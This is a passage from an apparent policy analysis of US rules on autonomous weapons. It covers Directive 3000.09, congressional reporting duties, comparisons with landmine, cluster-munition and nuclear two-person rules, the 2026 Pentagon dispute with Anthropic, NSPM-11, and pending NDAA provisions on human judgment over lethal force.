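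The Army's decision to field the munition would be hard to challenge for other reasons. A person who sues must show a concrete injury, and disapproval of a weapon does not count. The Act also excludes court review of "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". If the munition killed a bystander abroad, the victim's family would have an injury, but the law that lets people claim damages from the government excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from harm suffered in foreign countries. Claims by American soldiers hit by mistake would usually fail too, because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot use that law to claim for injuries connected to their service.

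The doctrine from *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) looks more promising. The Supreme Court held that the government must follow its own regulations while they are in force. Accardi was facing deportation, and the regulations required an appeals board to use its own judgment in his case. He claimed that the Attorney General had effectively decided the case in advance, and the Court said he was entitled to a hearing on that claim. So a court can enforce a rule that requires an official to exercise judgment.

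But the rule in that case protected a particular person. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Court let an agency relax procedures meant mainly to keep its own business orderly, unless this seriously harmed the party complaining. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), it found that an internal Social Security manual had no legal force. Courts sometimes hold the armed forces to their own rules, typically when a service member challenges a discharge. The senior review, by contrast, gives no individual a right to have a weapon reviewed, so a judge would probably treat it as an internal matter for the department.

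An outsider who has been directly harmed can at least get a court to hear the case. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered agencies and contractors to stop working with it. The company sued in March 2026 and won a preliminary injunction from one court, according to the Congressional Research Service, before an appeals court ruled against it in April. The case was about the government's treatment of a supplier and did not give Anthropic a way to enforce Directive 3000.09.

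### What Congress has asked to be told

Congress has attached three duties to the directive through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), each requiring the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees.

| Provision | What the Secretary must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 NDAA | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and reasons | Within 30 days |
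| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, excused from review by a waiver, under review, or not approved | By 31 December 2025, then yearly until the end of 2029 |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 NDAA | Each waiver, with the reason, the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last | Within 30 days, with no end date |

The last duty partly makes up for the directive's lack of a limit on how long a waiver can last, because the department must at least estimate the duration. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* also applies the duty to "any successor directive", so the department cannot escape it by renumbering the directive. If a new directive abolished the senior review, however, the department would have nothing to report, because there would be no review to waive. The same section added legal reviews to the yearly lists, so Congress should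 learn of any lethal autonomous weapon that did not undergo one.

Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA requires reports to congressional committees that should have shown how often the senior review is used. The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods" before it, presumably back to 2012. No copy appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committees received it. In March 2026, almost three months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

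Section 1066 does not require anyone to publish the report. The report must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the Pentagon can mark an unclassified document as "controlled" and restrict who sees it. Another law, quoted in a letter from the Office of Sen. Warren (2026), requires the Pentagon's operational test office to provide an unclassified version whenever a report is classified or "controlled unclassified", but Section 1066 has no such requirement.

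The lists also leave out weapons exempt from the review, so if the Army wrongly classified its munition as exempt, the munition would not appear on any of them. Section 251 covers only changes to Directive 3000.09, so it did not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about the April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV, the latest public version of that doctrine dates from 2018.

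### Cluster munitions and landmines

The Pentagon has dropped some of its earlier limits on weapons when they became inconvenient. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The ten-year delay gave the services time to develop replacements.

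The services did not develop enough replacement munitions. In November 2017, about 13 months before the limit was due to take effect, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The new one had no deadline and let commanders approve the use of older munitions until better ones were available in sufficient numbers. The old rule shaped what the services tried to buy but never forced the department to give up its existing stock.

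Congress had put a similar 1% limit on exports of cluster munitions into its spending laws. President Biden still sent older ones to Ukraine in 2023, because another statute let him override the limit. A statutory limit with a broad waiver may protect little more than an internal rule, though the President at least had to invoke the waiver openly.

US restraint in using cluster munitions has lasted longer than the 2008 policy. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in February that the United States had not used them in its own operations since 2009, and credited the stigma created by an international treaty that the United States never joined. The same statement criticised a reported Pentagon deal, worth at least $210 million, to buy new cluster shells from Israel. The lack of use is weak evidence that stigma alone caused the restraint, since US forces may have had little need for such weapons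 in the wars they were fighting.

Landmine policy has changed more often. In 2014 President Obama barred US forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. President Trump cancelled that policy in January 2020, when the White House said the restriction could put US troops at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored it in June 2022. In late 2024 he approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) describes this as a change to the Biden administration's own ban on such transfers.

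The latest reversal came in a memorandum signed on 2 December 2025, in which Hegseth announced that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy (Department of War, 2025). The memorandum lifted the geographic limits immediately, gave regional commanders the authority to use mines, and ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. The interim rules stay in force until Hegseth signs a replacement, and none appears to be public. The Washington Post's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* made the change public and described the memorandum as previously unreported.

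Setting these policies at a higher level did not protect them from reversal. In 2020 the Pentagon official Vic Mercado explained that Trump had moved landmine policy from the President to the Secretary of Defense, who was already responsible for policies on other conventional weapons, and he presented this as putting responsibility in the proper place. Biden moved landmine policy back to the President, and Trump cancelled the presidential policy again less than four years later.

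Still, one limit stayed in place through every reversal. The 2020 and 2025 policies both forbid operational use of "persistent" mines, which lack mechanisms to destroy or deactivate themselves. Under the 2025 policy, every activated mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days, with a backup that disables it if that fails. The Department of War acknowledges that its standards are in some respects stricter than the mine treaty the United States has accepted. The limit also helps US troops, who may need to cross the same ground later.

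It is less clear whether the reversal has changed how US forces fight. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes a report by anti-mine campaigners saying that US forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. If they did, the new policy may not have been the reason, because Biden's restrictions applied to anti-personnel mines.

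### The civilian-harm programme

A statute does not always solve this problem. The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian casualties was backed by two and still lost most of its capacity. The department began the programme with an action plan in August 2022 and issued an internal rule, Instruction 3000.17, in December 2023. Section 134 of title 10 of the US Code requires the department to have a civilian-harm policy and follow it. Section 184 requires the Secretary to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops guidance and training.

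The programme made progress at first. According to a July 2026 letter from ten Democratic lawmakers, led by Crow and Warren (2026), the inspector general found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Work had already slowed because of hiring delays and weak guidance from senior leaders. Their steering committee had been dormant since December 2024, the month before Trump took office.

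The programme then declined much faster. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), in February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes to it. Hegseth never announced a decision on them, but the department ended funding for parts of the programme. Regional commands gave up their civilian-harm staff, and the Center lost its leadership and key personnel. The inspector general later rated all 11 objectives "at risk".

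The department did this without formally repealing the instruction. Staff and money disappeared, and the inspector general concluded that the department no longer had everything it needed "to fully comply". Checking only whether the instruction was still in force would not have revealed the change. The same could happen to Directive 3000.09 if the department kept the senior review but left too few people to test weapons properly.

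Crow and Warren say that the policy office also withheld governing documents from the inspector general and refused to let investigators observe a committee meeting. They say the office produced no plan for returning to compliance and pointed instead to a review that was already six months overdue. Representative Adam Smith told an Army leader at a House hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

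The lawmakers are political opponents of the administration, but their account closely follows an official report and cites it page by page. The statutes gave the inspector general a legal standard to measure the department against, and gave members of Congress stronger grounds for complaint than a broken internal promise would have, but they did not restore the programme.

### Two-person control and human control of nuclear weapons

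The rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon has lasted far longer. It dates from the early Cold War and requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever someone has access to a weapon. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a single guard who turned traitor could not tamper with a weapon unobserved.

This is an internal military rule, yet it resembles a civilian mandate more closely than anything in Directive 3000.09 does. It requires a minimum number of people to be physically present and says what they must be able to do. It also costs money every day, because the military must train, screen and pay two people where one could do the work.

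Inspectors regularly test nuclear units on their procedures, and a unit that fails can lose its certification to handle nuclear weapons. Serious lapses can end careers. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because airmen had failed to check what they were loading. The Air Force removed several commanders and stripped a bomber wing of its nuclear certification. The next year, after a second nuclear mistake came to light, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general.

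The rule also serves a strong military interest. An unauthorised nuclear explosion would be a disaster for the armed forces themselves, and commanders gain little by letting one person handle a warhead faster. Autonomous weapons are different because removing the operator may make them faster or harder to jam.

Written policy on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is more recent. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when carrying out such a decision.

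When Trump rescinded Biden's rules on AI in national security in June 2026, he also ended their ban on removing people from nuclear decisions. The policy in the NDAA survived because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. But that policy only states what "should" happen, with no penalty or inspection to enforce it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a pending Senate bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

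### Why some rules last

| Rule | Backed by statute? | Did it serve the military's own interest? | Cost of obeying it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 limit on cluster munitions | Only for exports | Partly: unexploded bomblets also endanger US troops | High: most of the existing stock | Replaced before it took effect |
| Geographic limits on landmines | No | No, according to the Pentagon in 2020 and 2025 | Loss of an option in war | Reversed repeatedly |
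| Ban on persistent landmines | No, though a treaty sets weaker limits | Yes | Low once self-destructing mines were in stock | Kept |
| Civilian-harm programme | Yes | Yes, according to many officers | Staff and money | Rule kept, capacity mostly lost |
| Two-person rule | Not specifically | Yes, strongly | Extra staff every day | Kept and inspected |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Only reporting duties | Mostly | Low so far | Kept from 2012 into the 2023 text |

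Neither a statute nor military support was enough by itself to save the civilian-harm programme. No statute spells out the two-person rule, and the rule is expensive, so low cost cannot explain why it has survived. The military has a strong interest in it, and its inspections have consequences. With only six cases, chosen because they are well known, this comparison can suggest explanations but not prove one. The two-person rule is the only one of the six that routinely requires people to be present, and the only one that inspectors regularly enforce.

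The central standard of Directive 3000.09 has lasted under presidents of both parties, which is a good record for an internal rule. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) describes its 2017 amendment, made during Trump's first term, as purely administrative, and the 2023 revision kept the standard.

That standard had also required little of the services, which had put no weapon through the senior review by 2019. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, adds that the undefined phrase allowed officials to insist that the United States was not building "killer robots", which gave the department a reason to keep the phrase. The directive has not yet faced a public test like the one the cluster-munitions policy failed, in which obeying the rule would have meant giving up a weapon that commanders badly wanted. Its record since 2012 may therefore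 be a poor guide to how it would fare in one.

### The case for professional self-restraint

Defenders of internal rules argue that commanders do not want weapons they cannot control. A munition that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition, may kill friendly troops, and can give away a unit's position. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, made a similar point at a conference, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He could foresee AI determining what to hit, but said people must have confidence it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered."

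The landmine cases partly support this argument. Commanders want mines that turn themselves off, and the department kept the rule requiring this even when it discarded others. But the restrictions it discarded had protected civilians by denying commanders a weapon. Self-interest gives the military much more reason to make weapons reliable than to do without a reliable weapon or to keep a person in charge of one that works well alone.

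An argument that relies on officers' judgment has another weakness, because it also depends on the civilians above them. According to Crow and Warren, officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands told the inspector general that cutting the civilian-harm programme "harms readiness" and increases the risk to US forces. Bradley had called protecting civilians "critical to our success" at his confirmation hearing. The professionals largely behaved as the defenders would predict, but political appointees control the budget and can overrule them.

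Defenders also say that the military knows more about weapons than legislators do. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), when it refused to supervise the training of the Ohio National Guard after its troops had killed four students, partly because judges lacked the competence to do so. Directive 3000.09 drew on specialists, including Scharre, its lead drafter in 2012, who had served as an Army Ranger.

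Expertise helps in writing a rule. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024) reports that the civilian-harm plan adopted 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies, and few legislators could have assembled those recommendations. But the experts behind the 2008 cluster-munitions policy misjudged how quickly the services could replace their stock. Because the limit was an internal rule, the department could correct that mistake without waiting for Congress. It could have extended the deadline, but it chose to remove it.

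Congress can also use military expertise without leaving the military free to abandon the resulting policy. Section 134 requires a civilian-harm policy but lets Pentagon specialists write it. This made up for Congress's limited knowledge, but the department still controlled staff and spending. Earmarking money has not clearly solved that problem. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $11.6 million for analysing military operations and told the department to use it to reduce civilian harm. In July, Crow, Warren and their colleagues were still asking Hegseth what had happened to the money.

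## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the attempts to legislate

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. By mid-June, the Pentagon had clashed with one supplier over the limits it placed on the use of its models, President Trump had ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, and a Senate committee had voted to put parts of the old version into law.

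### The dispute with Anthropic

The supplier was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its safeguards ruled out using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the Pentagon wanted contract changes that removed both limits. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the company refused and that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March. The government told agencies and contractors to stop working with Anthropic.

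The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limits. Under an "any lawful use" clause, only the law and the government's own policies restrict what the military does with a model. Anthropic's safeguard was stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows some weapons to attack unsupervised. It was also harder to remove, because the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to change the contract but could rewrite the directive on its own.

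The Pentagon had good reason to worry about depending on a supplier with a veto. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to NOTUS, and a commander working at that pace can hardly ask a company to approve each mission. But a supplier that gives up its own limits has to rely on the Pentagon's, and the department has not always described those accurately. In June an official told NOTUS that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text contains no such requirement. If it did, Anthropic's safeguard on weapons would have added little.

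Anthropic sued, but an appeals court ruled against it in April. In June the President wrote much of the Pentagon's position into NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to prevent the use of a system that personnel depend on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers.

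The memorandum does not name Anthropic, and a single refusal may not count as a repeated pattern. But a supplier that insists on its own limits now risks losing its other national security contracts.

### The order to update the directive

NSPM-11 also ordered the rewrite. According to the White House text, the Secretary of War "shall issue an update" to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026. The directive is then "to be reviewed annually to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

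The order gives the drafters little guidance on what to keep. It calls for the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and requires the update to follow the memorandum's general policy, which is largely about faster adoption. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", but it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so authority must run through people. However, a commander who launches an unsupervised munition is still part of that chain, so the Pentagon could drop its existing standard and arguably still comply.

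The White House gives two main reasons for the new policy. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and it says competitors are deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". In the memorandum, the White House promises to combine speed with "rigorous oversight", but Small Wars Journal points out that the memorandum does not specify who would conduct that oversight or what it would involve.

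There is a reasonable case for yearly reviews. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy on this technology outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, replied in effect that the current text can accommodate them because its drafters made it adaptable. He was not very worried about an update, since he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. A directive that changed every year would also be harder for engineers to rely on, since they may need several years to develop a weapon.

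The first update was due within 90 days, or about 60 working days, while the department's standard timetable allows 160 working days for reissuing a directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to that deadline, among other things. In his letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Gallego (2026) doubted that anyone had sufficiently analysed how the changes might increase the risks to US forces. In his six questions, he returned to his warnings about accidents and lost bases. He also asked whether the United States briefs allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in or moves through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation, has its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

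Gallego also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from AI decision-support software. The 2023 directive may not cover such software if it doesn't control a weapon.

He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back. He also objected more broadly that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and therefore makes it easier to go to war. That objection applies even to weapons that work perfectly, so better testing would not resolve it.

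### Whether a new directive exists

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. As of June, Trump had only ordered a replacement, though some coverage that month referred to his "update" as if it already existed.

The department may be late, or it may have issued a new text without making it public, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy may be secret.

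Hegseth must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees do not have to tell anyone else. The 2023 text presumably remains in force until a replacement takes effect. However, an ally or a weapons company without access to unpublished rules cannot be sure which version applies.

The phrase "human judgment" may well remain in the rewritten directive. According to NDTV, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, used it in June when he said a planned network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Changes to the senior review, its exemptions and its waiver would matter more. Under NSPM-11, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to deploy a system quickly could easily see the review as one.

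### What the Senate bill would put into law

Congress could limit what a new directive can change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged the two armed services committees to do so, because the directive's key phrase is undefined and the Pentagon can rewrite the text without a vote in Congress. Horowitz agreed that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

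The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the idea in its draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes section 1647, on autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. Liang reports that the committee's language "largely tracks" a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The language also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), is therefore a useful guide to how the provisions might work, although the committee may have changed some details.

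#### Human judgment and supervision

The 2023 text requires designers to make human judgment possible. The Senate committee would also require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels" of it. The Coons–Reed bill would add a requirement that personnel "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons after deployment. These duties apply to the people using a weapon, so a well-designed display would not be enough if operators did not monitor it.

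The Coons–Reed bill also tries to define the appropriate levels, but its definition does not help much. It sorts weapons by the risk to life if they fail, with little or no risk at Level 1 and moderate or high risk at Level 2. The bill does not specify what an operator must do differently at Level 2, so the crew of a radar-hunting munition would know that it was dangerous but not how closely to watch it.

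The committee's text is more specific, according to Liang. It requires that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must also give its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. A munition that flew out of radio contact might fail these requirements, even though officials could approve it under the 2023 text.

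The committee also adopted Kelly's demand that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. This demand is weaker than it may sound, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that a machine chose, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep.

The Coons–Reed bill would let the Secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, but only after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This veto would give Congress much more power over individual weapons than it has now, but it might not survive in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn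 an executive decision without passing a new law.

The *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), a summary of the bill, says that weapons must have a manual override until they are about as reliable as crewed systems. Making supervision temporary in this way makes sense if the purpose of human oversight is to prevent accidents. A civilian mandate meant to preserve human influence would need a different rule, because this one ends people's role once the machines are reliable enough.

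#### The review, exemptions and testing

Both Liang and Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describe the Senate text as codifying the Pentagon's existing review process. The Coons–Reed version would also change it substantially:

- One official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, would conduct the reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The directive requires three officials to agree each time.
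- The first review would come before prototyping, which the directive leaves free of review.
- An approval would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant".
- Weapons that the Pentagon approved or exempted under the directive would need a new review unless they fell within one of the bill's own exceptions.

The expiry date is an improvement because the directive sets none. Relying on one official is a disadvantage, especially since that official's main job is to develop new technology. The rule on variants could also let the Army retrain its radar hunter many times within three years without another review, as long as each version counted as substantially similar.

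The bill's exemption for supervised defensive weapons is broader than the directive's because it does not require the weapon to defend a staffed base or a crewed ship. A gun at an unstaffed depot could therefore qualify.

Exempt weapons would also be free of the bill's testing requirements, which apply only to systems covered by its general policy. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon exempt from senior review must still be tested. The gap would start to matter if a new directive replaced that one, weakened the testing rules and relied on the statute instead.

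The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that covered systems work under realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. In the civilian-harm programme, the department has already lost the people needed to carry out a duty that remains in law.

#### Whether the clauses reach beyond weapons

The Coons–Reed bill at first appears much broader than the directive, because it applies its review to every "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. An AI capability would be Level 2 if its failure would severely affect its mission, or if it used certain private data. A program that scheduled fuel deliveries to a base could easily meet the first condition.

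But the bill exempts unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems", using almost the same words as the directive. The uncrewed supply vessel and the automated shell line would therefore fall outside it. The fuel program's status is less clear. If it counts as an autonomous system that is not a weapon, it is exempt, and the bill's rules for AI capabilities would cover very little outside weapons. If it is not exempt, officials would have to verify that it allowed human judgment "over the use of force", which a fuel schedule does not involve. The drafters apparently added AI to a review designed for weapons without adapting the criteria.

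Some parts of the Senate bill clearly extend beyond weapons. The Coons–Reed bill forbids using AI or autonomy to track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, with some exceptions. Liang says the committee's protection against surveillance is less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. Another clause, by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, requires the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". It only requires a study, but it comes close to a central concern behind a civilian mandate, since people who have lost their skills cannot take over from a machine.

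Other clauses would encourage automation. The Coons–Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, and Liang reports similar language in the committee's text. The Senate bill would also require the Pentagon to create an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed", and those uses could include office and supply work. Judging by its title, Section 322 would bring unmanned systems into the physical security of bases.

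The most direct protection for human workers may be a provision unrelated to AI, section 1106. Its title describes a ban on using funds for a hiring freeze, staff reduction or hiring delay "without cause" at a public shipyard. Such a ban could slow the replacement of shipyard workers by robots, although an official might argue that automation counts as cause.

| Senate provision, using the Coons–Reed wording where available | Does it reach beyond weapons? | Could the executive waive it? |
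|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and monitoring | Monitoring covers only weapons; unarmed platforms and non-weapon systems are exempt | For unmonitored weapons, after review and if no defence committee objects |
| Review before development and fielding | Possibly to some AI software | No general waiver, but it can waive an updated legal review |
| Testing | Possibly to some AI software | No general waiver, though the test director decides on some retests |
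| Ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | No | No, only another statute could allow it |
| Ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment | No | No, but the Pentagon could interpret the phrase loosely |
| Ban on tracking people in the United States without a warrant | Yes | No, though the ban has exceptions |
| Assessment of skills | Yes | It restricts nothing, so a waiver would matter little |

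The Coons–Reed bill's waiver for updated legal reviews is badly worded. The research under secretary may "temporarily" waive a review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest", and the clause sets no maximum length. The Deputy Secretary's waiver under the directive does not remove the services' duty to conduct a legal review. The bill would make the senior review harder to waive than it is now, but it would also give the Pentagon a new way to postpone updated legal reviews.

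The committee's nuclear ban is narrower than some senators wanted. It covers a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not stop AI from choosing the weapon's targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

### What the House has proposed

The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. According to Liang, it would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate bill, but it is less detailed. The Pentagon would therefore write the main limits itself, along with any waivers that Congress did not rule out.

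The House, however, goes further than the directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would need guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. The clause lists systems for planning operations, developing targets and recommending attacks. It would cover a program that gave a commander a ranked list of targets, even if it controlled no weapon. It would probably not cover a program that ordered spare parts, because that decision is too far removed from the use of force.

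Three House members have also proposed a stricter law. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 17 July. It would require any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", having a person merely watch the weapon might be enough. The bill would exempt missile defence.

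Another, more demanding clause in that bill would require commanders, for five years, to check any AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI. This gives a particular person a task with a clear result, which the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not. It would also make reflexive approval harder, since the commander would need a second source before attacking. A freight law could similarly require a dispatcher to check an AI system's decision to cut off a hospital's supplies against independent information, but this bill covers only weapons.

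### Where the defence bill stands

None of these provisions is law. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, but on 14 July a motion to bring it to the floor got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The House at first rejected the terms for debating its version, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records, but passed the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July.

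Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise as of 17 November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even provisions that appear in both chambers' drafts may be dropped. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that both chambers had included provisions to let the armed forces repair more of their own equipment, yet the House committee's chairman doubted that major reforms would survive the negotiations. The detailed rules on autonomous weapons appear only in the Senate bill, so they may be even easier to remove.

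If Congress does not enact the bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate provisions are based, is in line to chair the Senate committee, and Adam Smith, who has accused the Pentagon of breaking the law on civilian harm, is in line to chair its House counterpart. Supporters of stricter rules might therefore do better next year than in a hurried compromise now. The President could still veto the resulting bill, and the Pentagon could revise its directive again in the meantime.

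### Who would apply the rules

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command could affect how the directive is applied even if its wording stayed the same. He announced the command on 30 September and wants it to have "service-like authorities" over drones and other autonomous equipment. The military service that wants a weapon usually decides first whether the weapon needs senior review. If the new command took over that role, it would be responsible both for spreading autonomous weapons through the armed forces and for deciding which of them were exempt from review.

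Section 917 of the Senate bill would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense that it would have "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities". Unless Congress or the Pentagon also changed the review, senior officials outside the command would still have to approve the weapons subject to it, and they would depend heavily on the command's own account of what those weapons could do.

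The Pentagon intends to set up its Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress, if it can. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that aims for the command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the President a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation by statute. But according to the memorandum, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so he could give the organisation some of its powers before any law defined what it may do.
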